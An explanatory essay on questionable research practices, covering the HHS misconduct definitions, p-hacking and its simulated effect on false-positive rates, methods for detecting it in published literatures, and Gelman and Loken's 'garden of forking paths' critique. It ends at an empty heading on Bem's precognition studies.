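# Questionable research practices between honest error and fraud

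## Honest error, fraud and the practices between them

Questionable research practices are ways of collecting, analysing or reporting data that tend to mislead, usually to the researcher's advantage, without amounting to fraud. A scientist may try several analyses and publish the one that worked, or measure five outcomes and report two. She invents nothing, and she may sincerely believe the resulting paper. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers who study science itself have tried to find out how common these practices are, how much harm they do and what prevents them. Much of their evidence comes from psychology.

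Questionable research practices fall between honest error and fraud, as an imaginary study of memory training can illustrate. A psychologist randomly assigns 100 volunteers to two groups of 50. Only one group trains for a month, and then everyone tries to recall a list of 40 words. The trained group averages 21.7 words and the untrained group 20.0. The difference of 1.7 words is in the direction she hoped for, but it is slightly too small to pass the statistical test that journals usually expect.

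Suppose first that an assistant, copying scores into a spreadsheet, types 21 for an untrained volunteer who recalled 12 words. The untrained average rises by 0.18 words and the gap shrinks to 1.52. The same slip in a trained volunteer's row would have widened the gap. This is an honest error, a mistake that someone makes without intent or recklessness and does not choose for its result.

Suppose instead that the data are typed correctly, but the psychologist notices that one trained volunteer recalled only 7 words. Perhaps he was ill or had stopped trying. She removes him, which raises the trained group's average to 22.0 and the gap to 2.0 words, and the study passes the test. There may be a good reason to leave him out, but she looked for one only after seeing a disappointing result from the full data, and her paper mentions neither the volunteer nor the earlier result.

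Or she could keep everyone and type in thirty more scores, for trained volunteers who never existed. That is fraud on anybody's definition.

### What the US rule covers

Fraud here means fabricating or falsifying data or results. American regulators use a broader term, research misconduct, which also includes plagiarism. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the rule for biomedical and behavioural research funded by the US Public Health Service. The current version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), has applied in full since 1 January 2026. It defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes,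 results or words without credit. The definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

A finding of misconduct requires more than an act of this kind, according to the 12 August 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The act must also depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and the researcher must have committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or HHS must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Whoever decides the case must give due consideration to any credible evidence of honest error that the accused presents.

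Under the HHS definitions of the three mental states, acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, acting knowingly means being aware of it, and acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. None of the definitions includes a wish to deceive. Deleting the volunteer therefore comes uncomfortably close to misconduct, because the psychologist knew that she was deleting him, and falsification includes omitting data. Her best defence would probably be that colleagues in her field routinely drop odd scores, so she had not departed far from accepted practice.

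HHS's Office of Research Integrity proposed a definition of honest error in 2023, then dropped it after most commenters on the definition called it unnecessary. Other commenters wanted the office to add questionable research practices to the definition of misconduct. It declined, saying that the existing wording matched the government-wide policy of 2000. Universities may still discipline researchers for these practices under their own rules.

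Other definitions of misconduct are broader. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2013) quotes one endorsed by the medical journal BMJ and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors. It covers any behaviour, "intentional or not, that falls short of good ethical and scientific standards". Under this definition, deleting the volunteer is misconduct, and a typing error might be too if it was careless enough.

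### Where the middle category came from

Questionable research practices are much older than the term. *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (2026) notes that the mathematician Charles Babbage described four kinds of scientific dishonesty in 1830. He called one of them 'cooking', which included making a great many observations and keeping only those that agreed.

The term "questionable research practices" dates from *Responsible Science* (1992), a National Academies report by a 22-member US panel. Federal agencies at the time defined misconduct to include "other serious deviations from accepted research practices". The panel unanimously rejected that clause, fearing that someone could use it against a scientist whose methods were merely new or unorthodox. It wanted to confine misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so it put questionable practices in a separate category.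 These included poor record-keeping, undeserved authorship, neglect of junior staff, refusal to share data, and the use of inappropriate statistics to make findings look more significant.

The panel held that these practices did not "directly damage the integrity of the research process", although they could affect scientific conclusions. That judgement now looks wrong about statistical practices. In 2017 the National Academies kept the 1992 definition of misconduct but urged scientists to recognise many of the questionable practices as "detrimental", such as misleading uses of statistics that fall short of falsification.

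### The 2025 definition

For three decades people used the term "questionable research practices" without agreeing on what it meant. In 2022 a group of 37 researchers, most of them psychologists early in their careers, met at a conference in Victoria, Canada, and online to write a definition and collect as many examples as possible. Nineteen of them went on to publish the work as *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025). Their definition covers every stage of work with data, from production and storage to analysis, interpretation and sharing. A practice is questionable if it is "likely to produce misleading conclusions", usually ones that suit the researcher. The definition excludes practices that the researcher's field prohibits, such as fraud, and random errors, such as the accidental loss of data.

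The group removed every reference to intent from the definition during revision, reasoning that people also fall into these practices through ignorance or social pressure. Flores-Kanter (2026), in *Commentary on Nagy et al. (2025)*, objects that without intent the definition cannot explain what separates a questionable practice from fraud.

The list runs to 40 practices, which Nagy and colleagues sorted by the phase of research in which they occur.

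| Phase | Practices | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | Choosing a biased measurement |
| Data collection | 4 | Deciding when to stop by looking at the results |
| Data processing | 7 | Excluding data points |
| Data analysis | 5 | Adding control variables ad hoc |
| Write-up | 14 | Presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first |
| Publication | 5 | Publishing some studies and shelving others |

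The psychologist's deletion of the volunteer belongs under data processing. But the write-up has twice as many entries as any other phase, and many of those are omissions of outcomes, tests or hypotheses that the researcher had. Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues (2026) build their own classification on this idea in *Questionable Research Practices*. They call a practice questionable to the extent that it omits, adds or manipulates information that affects what a study communicates. They also stress that the same act can be valid in one setting and invalid in another. Dropping an outlier is sometimes right, which is a large part of why a list of forbidden acts can't determine which practices are questionable.

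Estimates of how many scientists use questionable research practices vary widely with how the question is asked. Nagy and colleagues describe a 2012 survey of 2,155 American psychologists in which the share who admitted to using a practice at least once in their careers ranged from 1.7 to 66.5 percent across ten practices. A later survey of 1,138 German psychologists used less ambiguous questions and accounted for how often people repeated each practice. Its prevalence estimate was about a fifth of the American one. The lower figure is the better guide to how much of the published literature is affected, because a researcher who admits to a practice may have used it in only one paper.

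### Reading the memory study's statistics

To test her result, the psychologist starts from a null hypothesis, the supposition that training makes no difference to recall. Even if that were true, the two averages would rarely match, because chance decides which volunteers land in which group. How far apart chance tends to push them depends on how much people vary and how many of them there are. Say that scores within each group have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 words. With 50 people per group, the typical size of a chance gap, known as the standard error, is

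5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1 word.

The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. For the full data, with a gap of 1.7 words, p is about 0.09. Removing the volunteer who scored 7 widens the gap to 2.0 and reduces the spread of the scores, so p falls to about 0.04. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so removing this one volunteer makes the result significant.

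The 0.05 threshold limits false positives, which are significant results where there is no effect. If the training did nothing, and psychologists ran this study 100 times with a single analysis fixed beforehand, about 5 of the 100 would come out significant. People often misread a p-value of 0.04 as a 4 percent chance that the training is useless. It can't be that chance, because the calculation assumes that the training is useless.

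The false positive rate stays at 5 percent only if the analysis is fixed beforehand. A psychologist who would have accepted p = 0.04 from the full data, but who looks for outliers to remove when she sees 0.09, has given herself a second chance at significance. Her false positive rate is above 5 percent, and readers can't work out how far above because the paper reports only one test. Running several analyses and reporting those that reach significance is called p-hacking, and 13 of the 40 practices in the Bestiary come under that heading.

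A p-value is also a poor guide to whether an effect is big enough to care about. The effect size measures how big it is. Here it is 1.7 words, or 0.34 when divided by the standard deviation to allow comparison with other studies. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of half a word would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.025, but hardly anyone would pay for a month of training to gain half a word.

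Power is the probability that a study reaches significance when there is a real effect of a given size. If training truly adds 2 words, a study with 50 people per group has a power of about 50 percent, so it will miss the effect about half the time. With 100 people per group, the power is about 80 percent.

Low power also leads significant results to exaggerate the effect. With 50 people per group, the gap must reach about 2 words to be significant. If the training really adds only 1 word, roughly one study in six will find a significant benefit, and each of those will put it at about double the true value or more. A journal that printed only those studies would give its readers a badly inflated figure even if every psychologist had behaved impeccably.

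### What checking misses

A reviewer who worries about mistakes can compare the spreadsheet with the original answer sheets, recompute the averages and rerun the code. Those checks would find the 21 that should have been 12. A reviewer who suspects forgery looks for evidence that the participants existed, such as consent forms, appointment records and payments. Thirty invented volunteers would not have left these records. Technology has also improved forgery checks, and HHS cited the use of artificial intelligence to detect falsified images as one of the developments that led it to revise its rule.

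Neither reviewer would find a problem in the file with 99 volunteers. Every score is genuine, the assistant copied each one correctly, and the code returns 0.04 every time. Somebody would have to tell them that there was a hundredth volunteer and that the first p-value was 0.09. If the psychologist had shared all 100 rows, a careful reader might have noticed that the paper used only 99. If she had disclosed the exclusion, the reader could have asked for the reason, but still might not have learned that she excluded the volunteer after seeing the first result.

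Selection also biases the combined results of many studies more than typing errors do. Typing errors fall on both sides, so across many studies they tend to cancel, though they add some noise. Choices that researchers make because they improve the result all push in the same direction, so averaging more studies only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Tamás Nagy, who co-led the Bestiary project, made a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *International Team Constructs Definition, Inventory of Questionable Research Practices* (2025), likening the practices to "a death by a thousand cuts for scientific credibility". Fanelli and colleagues, however, cite work suggesting that some of the practices harm research less than people believe, and that under certain conditions selective publication may even help it.

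How much a reviewer can detect depends on what the researcher shares. For each of the 40 practices, Nagy and colleagues asked whether a reader with doctoral-level training in methods and some knowledge of the topic could detect it after reading the publication. The possible answers were yes, no and maybe. "Maybe" meant that the reader would need extra effort or material, such as the data or a preregistration (a time-stamped record of the hypotheses and methods from before the researcher saw any data).

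## P-hacking as a search for a significant result

The psychologist who removed the volunteer with 7 words did very little p-hacking, since she ran two analyses and reported one. She could also have measured other kinds of memory, recruited more people or adjusted for age, and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. Each of these steps can be good research. The problem is trying them until one gives a significant result and then leaving the others out of the paper.

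### How extra tests add up

If the training does nothing, a single test fixed beforehand has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing. If the psychologist tests two unrelated outcomes, the chance that neither is significant is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. For k independent tests it is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k.

This comes to about 23 percent for 5 tests, 40 percent for 10 and 64 percent for 20.

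In the formula, k is the number of tests the researcher is prepared to run, which may be more than she does run. If her first test gives a significant result, she will stop, and her paper will truthfully describe a single test. But she would have run a second test if the first had failed, and her long-run error rate includes the times when that happens.

Correlated tests inflate the false-positive rate less than independent tests do, because their false positives tend to occur together. With two tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 5 percent plus 5 percent, minus the chance that both are false positives. For independent tests, that overlap is 0.25 percent, so the chance is 9.75 percent. If the second outcome is the first in different units, the overlap is the full 5 percent, and the chance stays at 5 percent. For two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 9 percent.

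A researcher who reports running k tests can correct for them by dividing the significance threshold by k. For five independent tests, dividing a threshold of 0.05 by 5 gives 0.01 per test and a combined false positive rate of 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent. P-hacking prevents this correction because nobody outside the laboratory knows k, and the researcher may not have kept count.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that p-hacking raises the error rate only under one theory of testing, which compares an "actual" error rate of 0.098 with the nominal 0.05. On a rival view, which the paper calls formal inference, only the nominal rate of the reported test matters. This view may be a coherent account of what a single test means, but it is little help to a reader who wants to know how often p-hacked papers will mislead her, because the search determined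 which test she sees.

### The main forms

The simplest method is to measure several outcomes. The psychologist could test memory for words, faces, numbers and stories, then write a paper only about faces. In the 2012 survey of American psychologists, about 65 percent admitted to leaving an outcome out of a report.

Optional stopping means checking the results as the data come in and ending the study once they are significant. This produces false positives, even though more data are usually better, because the p-value fluctuates as people are added. A researcher who stops the first time it falls below 0.05 ignores the possibility that it would have risen again. Suppose there is no real effect, and she starts with 10 people per group and tests again each time she adds one person to each group, up to 50 per group. She will get a significant result 22 percent of the time. If she could keep adding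 people indefinitely, she would be certain to get one eventually.

A researcher could also run three groups, say memory training, crosswords and no activity, and report only the comparison that was significant. Dropping a condition like this usually raises the false-positive rate less than switching outcomes does. If she compares each active group with the same no-activity group, half of the data stay the same from one test to the next, so the tests are correlated.

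Researchers can also search for a significant result by changing which covariates they adjust for. Covariates are background variables, such as age or education. Random assignment doesn't balance the groups perfectly, so adjusting for age shifts the estimated effect of training a little, and adjusting for education shifts it again. Each adjustment produces a new p-value. The shifts are larger when the covariate is related to the outcome, which is also when adjusting for it is easiest to defend.

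Outlier rules are perhaps the easiest to justify afterwards. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reviewed roughly 30 articles in one leading journal to see how psychologists decide which responses in a timed task are too slow to count. Some removed the slowest 2.5 percent and others the slowest 10 percent. Fixed cutoffs ranged from 1 to 5 seconds. None of these rules is plainly wrong, so a researcher who tries four of them can give a respectable reason for whichever she keeps.

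### Four liberties and a false positive rate of 61 percent

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments to find out how much such choices matter in combination. They drew 15,000 random samples, starting with two groups of 20 people and no real difference between them, and let an imaginary researcher take up to four liberties. She could test two correlated outcomes and their average. She could add 10 people per group if the result with the first 20 was not significant. She could adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differed by gender. She could also run three conditions and report a comparison of any two, or a trend across all three.

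| Liberties taken | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| Two outcomes | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Ten more people per group | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Gender as a covariate | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Three conditions | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcomes and extra people | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcomes, extra people and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

No single liberty raises the false positive rate at the 0.05 threshold above 13 percent, but all four together raise it to 61 percent. Three ways to treat the outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to handle the conditions allow up to 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses. If these were independent, the formula would give a false positive rate of about 98 percent. The actual rate is much lower because the analyses reuse most of the same data.

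The team also p-hacked two real experiments, choosing a claim that no reader could believe. In the second, as they first described it, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", an instrumental track that came with Windows 7, and then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After the team adjusted for father's age, the Beatles group averaged 20.1 years old and the other group 21.5 (p = 0.040), which appeared to show that the song had made people almost a year and a half younger.

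Every statement in that account was true, but the paper later prints a fuller version that shows how the result came about. The study had 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by the children's band the Wiggles. The researchers checked the results after roughly every 10 participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. They asked a dozen questions, including the square root of 100 and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award. Father's age was only one of the covariates they could have used, and the significant result depended on controlling for it. Without that control, the groups' average ages were 20.3 and 21.2 years, with p = 0.33. The students also reported how old they felt, and the Beatles listeners felt older, though not significantly so.

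A song can't change a date of birth, so the age gap between the groups had to come from chance differences in who was assigned to each group, plus a search for the analysis that made the gap look large. In the other experiment, among 30 students, those who heard "Hot Potato" felt older than those who heard "Kalimba" (p = 0.033). That a song could have this effect is unlikely but not impossible, and a reader might well have accepted the claim without the experiment on actual age for comparison.

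The paper proposed that authors disclose how they had decided when to stop collecting data, list every measure and condition, and report the results with excluded people put back and covariates taken out. They would also collect at least 20 observations per group. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later checked how researchers had used these rules. Of 23 articles in three leading journals that cited the paper for its disclosure rules, only 4 cited it for full disclosure. The most popular rule was the minimum of 20 per group, which the three now regard as far too low. They also recalled that they and many colleagues had p-hacked for years, thinking of it as like jaywalking, until the simulations convinced them that it was "wrong the way it is wrong to rob a bank".

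### Which forms do most damage

In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) collected 12 forms of p-hacking from the literature and simulated each at several levels of persistence, always with no true effect. They tried to keep these levels realistic by assuming that no researcher would write a program to run through every option. Even so, a single form could typically raise the false positive rate to 30 percent or more.

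The most severe effects came from two forms of p-hacking that had attracted little attention. One is transforming variables, for example by replacing each score with its logarithm, square root or reciprocal. Trying these on one variable raised the false-positive rate above 25 percent. The other is choosing among ways to fill in missing data. Many of these methods estimate the missing values from trends in the remaining data, so they can make a weak accidental trend look stronger. The harm grows with the share of missing data.

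Several other forms of p-hacking raised the false-positive rate less. Switching between the standard test and its common alternatives raised it to about 7.5 percent, and splitting a continuous variable such as age into categories raised it to about 10 percent. Repeating the test within two subgroups, such as men and women, raised it to slightly more than 10 percent, and the rate rose quickly with further ways of dividing the sample. Rounding a p-value of 0.051 down to 0.05 by itself raises the rate only from 5 to 5.1 percent.

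Across all 12 forms, the false-positive rate depended mainly on how many tests the researcher ran and how much the data changed between them, so the ranking of the forms is not fixed. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes gave a rate of about 40 percent, as the formula predicts, while choosing among a few closely related ones gave far less. Later steps also add less than earlier ones. Trying several outlier rules raised the rate by about 10 percentage points on its own, but by only 3.5 at the end of a chain of other attempts.

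Larger samples seldom reduced the rate of false positives, because the significance test already allows for sample size. A useless treatment has a 5 percent chance of passing the test whether each group has 30 people or 300. A larger sample does shrink the spurious effect, so a reader who looks at the effect size may notice that it is trivial. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced false positives more, though by less than the tenfold reduction researchers would get without p-hacking.

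### Traces in a literature

If a treatment does nothing and researchers test it honestly, every p-value is equally likely, so about as many studies will land between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.04 and 0.05. If the treatment works, very small p-values are the most common, and larger ones are progressively rarer. Neither pattern has a rise just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. But a researcher who starts with a p-value of 0.09 and makes small changes until the result is significant will usually end up between 0.04 and 0.05, so many such researchers can create a rise just below the threshold.

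In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (2015), Head, Holman and colleagues searched for this bump using software that extracted p-values from open-access papers. In the results sections of medical and health papers, they counted 1,477 values between 0.04 and 0.045 and 1,785 between 0.045 and 0.05. They found the same pattern when they pooled the disciplines, and concluded that p-hacking was widespread. They also found that about three-quarters of all significant values were below 0.025, compared with the half expected if there were no real effects and no p-hacking. They took this as evidence that most researchers were studying real effects, and judged that p-hacking probably did not overturn many conclusions from meta-analyses.

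The bump disappeared on reanalysis. *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)* (Hartgerink, 2017) noted that researchers often round p-values to two decimal places, which produces clusters at exactly 0.04 and 0.05. The original comparison had left out values of exactly 0.045 and exactly 0.05. Restoring only the 0.045s made the two intervals slightly unequal but reversed the result, with 20,114 values in the lower interval and 18,132 in the upper. Other comparisons that allowed for rounding also found no bump. The best-known evidence of widespread p-hacking therefore depended on which values the analysts had excluded.

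The absence of a bump just below 0.05 doesn't show that the literature is free of p-hacking, because many kinds of p-hacking don't produce one. A researcher who runs ten tests and reports the smallest p-value, instead of the first one below 0.05, produces an excess of very small values, much as a real effect would. Better tests use the shape of the whole distribution. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019) worked out which shapes are possible without p-hacking. Where journals also favour significant results, their tests can only detect p-hacking and publication bias jointly. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) found that such tests can easily miss p-hacking.

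Sometimes no test can detect p-hacking from published statistics. Faridani (2025) proves this in *When is p-hacking detectable?* using t-statistics. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which makes it 1.7 in the full memory study. Without p-hacking, it equals the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise from a bell curve. Suppose that true effects across a field follow a bell curve with the same spread as the noise, and that every researcher runs two tests with independent noise and reports the larger t-statistic. Each reported t-statistic is then one draw from a bell curve (the effect) plus the larger of two other draws (the noise). In a second field, nobody p-hacks, so the noise is a single draw, but the true effects are distributed like the larger of two draws. The reported t-statistics have exactly the same distribution in both fields,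 so nobody could tell from them whether researchers had p-hacked or the true effects were larger.

A researcher who runs the second test only when the first fails is easier to detect, because this always leaves a jump in the distribution of results at the significance threshold. Faridani built a test that, given enough data, can detect any p-hacking that leaves a trace in the distribution. It found distortions in 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in top economics journals, across all four research designs examined, but none in 17,680 t-statistics from large medical trials.

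All of these methods need many results, and a single paper rarely has enough. One p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is weak evidence of p-hacking. If training adds 2 words, an honest study with 50 people per group will produce a p-value in that range about 4 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if training does nothing. *Tempest in a teacup*, an analysis of p-hacking in organisational research, estimates that a reliable search for a bump just below 0.05 could require about 22,000 p-values. Even a clear bump would show only that some of those papers were p-hacked, not which ones.

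Readers can sometimes detect p-hacking from the paper itself. They can recalculate a p-value from the other reported statistics to catch false rounding, and can sometimes spot undisclosed exclusions when the reported sample sizes are inconsistent. A run of significant results in small studies is also suspicious. Four studies with 50 percent power will all reach significance only about 6 percent of the time, so an author who reports four significant results out of four was lucky, p-hacked or left some failures out.

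### How much does p-hacking explain?

The blog essay *False False Positive Psychology* argues that p-hacking is hard work, although the 61 percent figure made it look like an easy way to prove anything. Each liberty alone produces a false positive at most 12.6 percent of the time. Reaching 61 percent requires taking all four in every study, which the essay calls massive p-hacking and considers close to fraud. Even then, about two in five attempts fail, so the probability of two successes in a row is only about 36 percent. Strong results also remain hard to get, since only 21.5 percent of attempts reach the 0.01 significance level.

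The essay also simulated the design of the Beatles experiment. The search found a significant result about 40 percent of the time at the first test, and 77 percent of the time if the researcher was willing to continue past 200 people per group. Only 6 percent of the significant results had p below 0.01, so the essay advises readers of psychology journals to disregard results with p-values above 0.01.

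If massive p-hacking were normal, most published findings should look like those simulated successes, but the essay reports that they do not. It estimates from the distribution of published results that about 15 percent of findings in social psychology are false positives, with a margin of error from 10 to 47 percent. Such estimates deserve caution because Faridani's proof implies that the distribution alone cannot show how much selection has exaggerated the effects. A companion post, *How Prevalent Is Dumb P-Hacking?* (2021), adds that p-hacking through covariates or optional stopping seems uncommon because it is inefficient, and that unreported small studies and multiple outcomes are to blame instead. However, Stefan and Schönbrodt describe a comparison that provides some evidence against the claim about covariates. Articles that gave only covariate-adjusted results had p-values crowded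 towards 0.05, while articles that also gave the unadjusted results did not.

The original team replies that 61 percent is a low estimate, because researchers can take many more than four liberties and can also adjust the hypothesis. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, explain that p-hacking can also produce papers with several studies. A researcher who wants four significant results for a false idea, all in the predicted direction, needs about 160 studies on average if she never p-hacks. If p-hacking raises her false positive rate to 61 percent, she needs about 13, nine of which fail and go unpublished. Running 13 studies is still a lot of work, but it is feasible over a few years, while running 160 is not.

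Nelson and colleagues also argue that p-hacking explains why, for decades, nearly all published psychology studies succeeded even though most studies were too small to detect the effects being studied. If researchers had abandoned each failed study, they would have noticed how often they failed and recruited more people. Nelson and colleagues think researchers instead p-hacked the failures into successes and so never learned that their samples were too small.

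The reply is convincing for results just under 0.05 but much less so for strong ones. A literature full of p-values near 0.001 would most likely reflect real effects. Even if the objection holds, p-hacking is still a serious problem when an effect is real but small, because a search that turns p = 0.15 into 0.04 usually exaggerates the effect. The essay accepts this and considers inflated effects a bigger problem than false positives.

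False findings can also be common without any p-hacking. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* argues that the share of findings that replicate depends mainly on how many of the tested ideas were true. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, 10 of them true, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate. Honest testing will give 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones on average, so 36 percent of the significant results are wrong. But p-hacking still matters in such a field. If it raises the false positive rate to 10 percent, about half of the significant results are wrong. At 30 percent, nearly three-quarters are wrong, even if the researchers also detect every true effect.

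Which of these rates is realistic depends on how hard researchers search, and nobody has measured that. Surveys ask whether researchers have ever dropped an outcome or checked their data early, but not how many other analyses they would have tried before giving up.

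## The garden of forking paths

In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis still has a multiple-comparisons problem if she chose it after looking at the data, because different data would have led her to a different analysis. Even a full count of the analyses she ran would therefore not always reveal her false positive rate. The title comes from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, and American Scientist published an edited version of the paper as *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014).

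Gelman had earlier described such work as "fishing expeditions", but he and Loken came to regret the phrase. It suggests that researchers knowingly run test after test until they find something, which Gelman and Loken doubt is common. It also falsely reassures researchers who know they ran only one test, because they conclude that warnings about fishing don't apply to them.

### One test, chosen by looking

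Suppose the psychologist with the memory study keeps all 100 volunteers. Before testing anything, she plots the scores by age. Half the people in each group are under 40. Among the younger volunteers, the trained group recalled 3.0 more words than the untrained group, while among the older ones the gap was 0.4. She decides that training must work best on younger brains, runs a single test on the younger volunteers, gets a p-value of about 0.04 and reports it. If the larger gap had been among the older volunteers, she would have tested them instead and reasoned that older people have more to gain.

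Now suppose that training does nothing, and imagine her repeating the study many times. The two age groups contain different people, so their results are independent. They are also the same size, so the larger gap, in whichever direction, will have the smaller p-value (ignoring small differences in spread). Her one test is therefore significant whenever at least one of the two possible tests would have been. That gives her the false positive rate of two independent tests,

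1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

A colleague who tested both age groups and reported the better result would have exactly the same false-positive rate, because using the plot to choose which group to test had the same effect as testing both.

Her false positive rate rises because she used the size of the gap to choose which age group to test, and the test measures that same gap. If she had tossed a coin instead, the rate would have stayed at 5 percent. It would also have stayed at 5 percent if she had picked the group with more people, even though that choice depends on the data too.

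With more subgroups, a glance at the data can take the place of many tests. A reader of Gelman's *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* describes a trial of three doses of a drug. The researchers notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and they test only that difference. Three doses and two sexes make six groups, which form 15 possible pairs. If the drug does nothing and the groups are equal in size, testing only the most different pair will give a false positive more than a third of the time.

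### The four procedures

Gelman and Loken describe four ways to test a hypothesis. In their notation, y is the data and T is the test statistic, such as the t-statistic. φ (phi) stands for the choices an analysis leaves open, including whom to exclude, which covariates to adjust for and which subgroup to compare.

| Procedure | Notation | In the memory study |
|---|---|---|
| A simple test with no choices to make | T(y) | Only one comparison is possible |
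| A test chosen in advance | T(y; φ) | She commits to the younger volunteers before seeing any scores |
| One test chosen in light of the data | T(y; φ(y)) | She tests whichever age group shows the larger gap |
| Fishing | T(y; φⱼ) for j = 1, …, J, reporting the best | She tests both age groups and reports the better result |

If the psychologist chooses her analysis in advance, φ is a constant, and she would run the same analysis on any data. If her choices depend on the data, φ(y) is a function, and a different dataset could have led her to a different analysis. But she sees the function's value only for the data she has, so it looks like a constant to her, and each decision seems to follow from her theory and common sense.

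A researcher who fishes, or p-hacks, has several p-values and could disclose them all, whereas forking produces only one, so she has nothing to disclose or feel guilty about. Gelman and Loken think this explains why arguments over particular papers go unresolved. The critic means that the researchers chose their test in light of the data, but the researchers hear an accusation of fishing and truthfully deny it. Everyone then takes the denial to mean that they chose the test in advance.

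According to the American Scientist version, a single data-dependent test has "the same effect" as deliberate fishing. That is true of the two age groups, but not of every fork. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, separates forks where the researcher is seeking a significant result from "result-neutral" ones, such as a rule to take logarithms whenever the scores are badly skewed. He calculates that even three neutral forks create eight potential tests and raise the false positive rate to 33.66 percent, which is 1 − 0.95⁸. This looks too high, because the formula assumes eight independent tests and a researcher who would report a success on any of them. If she follows only one path per dataset, for reasons unconnected with the gap between the groups, her false positive rate stays at about 5 percent. Many real forks probably fall in between, because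 a researcher who decides on exclusions after seeing the group averages can't easily tell what swayed her.

### Red and pink shirts

Gelman and Loken's most detailed case is a 2013 paper by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy. Beall and Tracy surveyed 100 women online and 24 college students, and reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to be wearing a red or pink shirt. They theorized that red and its lighter shades signal sexual interest.

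Gelman and Loken found choices at every step of Beall and Tracy's study. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days, whereas a US government health site gave days 10 to 17. Another paper on the menstrual cycle, about voting and published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy had meant to limit the internet sample to women under 40, but it included women as old as 47. They kept nine of the 24 students in the analysis even though those nine broke a rule about how recently they had menstruated. Across both samples, they excluded 31 percent of the women for being too unsure of their dates. A difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory.

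Tracy and Beall's long reply appears in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my critique* (Gelman, 2013). They said they had asked only about shirts, so they could not have picked shirts from a longer list of clothes. They had combined red and pink because pink is light red. They had taken days 6 to 14 from earlier studies before running any analysis, and had never tried another window. They had reported results with and without debatable exclusions. They added that two independent samples would both reach significance by chance only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of the time, and asked how many researcher degrees of freedom it would take to turn that into a likely false positive.

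Gelman's answer did not include the calculation, but a rough version is possible. If the researchers could choose freely among five independent analyses in each sample, each sample would give a false positive about 23 percent of the time, and both would do so about 5 percent of the time. If they had to use the same analysis for both samples, they would need about 20 independent versions to reach 5 percent. A few options each for days, colours, ages and exclusions multiply to more than 20 versions, but these would overlap heavily. The second sample therefore makes chance a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule it out.

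Gelman instead accepted the two researchers' account of what they had done, but argued that they would also have reported a finding if the results had been different. Pink alone might have stood out, or the pattern might have appeared in only one sample, which they could have explained by saying that students and older women behave differently. He added that even white and grey shirts could have fitted the theory, as a background that sets off the pink of a face. A commenter on his blog objected that it was unfair to assume they would have stretched the theory that far, when they had plainly set out to study red. The commenter has a point, since an analysis that nobody would have found convincing hardly counts as a forking path. But analyses of red alone or pink alone are much harder to dismiss.

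Others found the charge baffling. *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink* (2015) notes that researchers often combine conditions, and that nobody had shown Beall and Tracy trying one set of colours after another. On this account, Gelman backed away from an accusation of fishing and replaced it with one that applied even to a single test. The new accusation is awkward to answer because it concerns what people would have done with data they never had.

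That behaviour was later partly visible in this case. Tracy and Beall ran a new study and found no effect. They then proposed that the effect depends on the weather, found some support for the idea in their earlier data, and tested it successfully on 209 new participants. When they pooled all 779 participants, now counting days 7 to 14 as fertile, the odds of wearing red or pink were 1.76 times as high on fertile days (p = 0.046). The original samples had given ratios of 3.85 and 8.67. Gelman observed that they had done different analyses when given different data. They had also published the failure and tested their new idea on fresh data, which is good practice, but the episode makes it hard to maintain that their theory allowed only one analysis.

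### Bem's experiments on precognition

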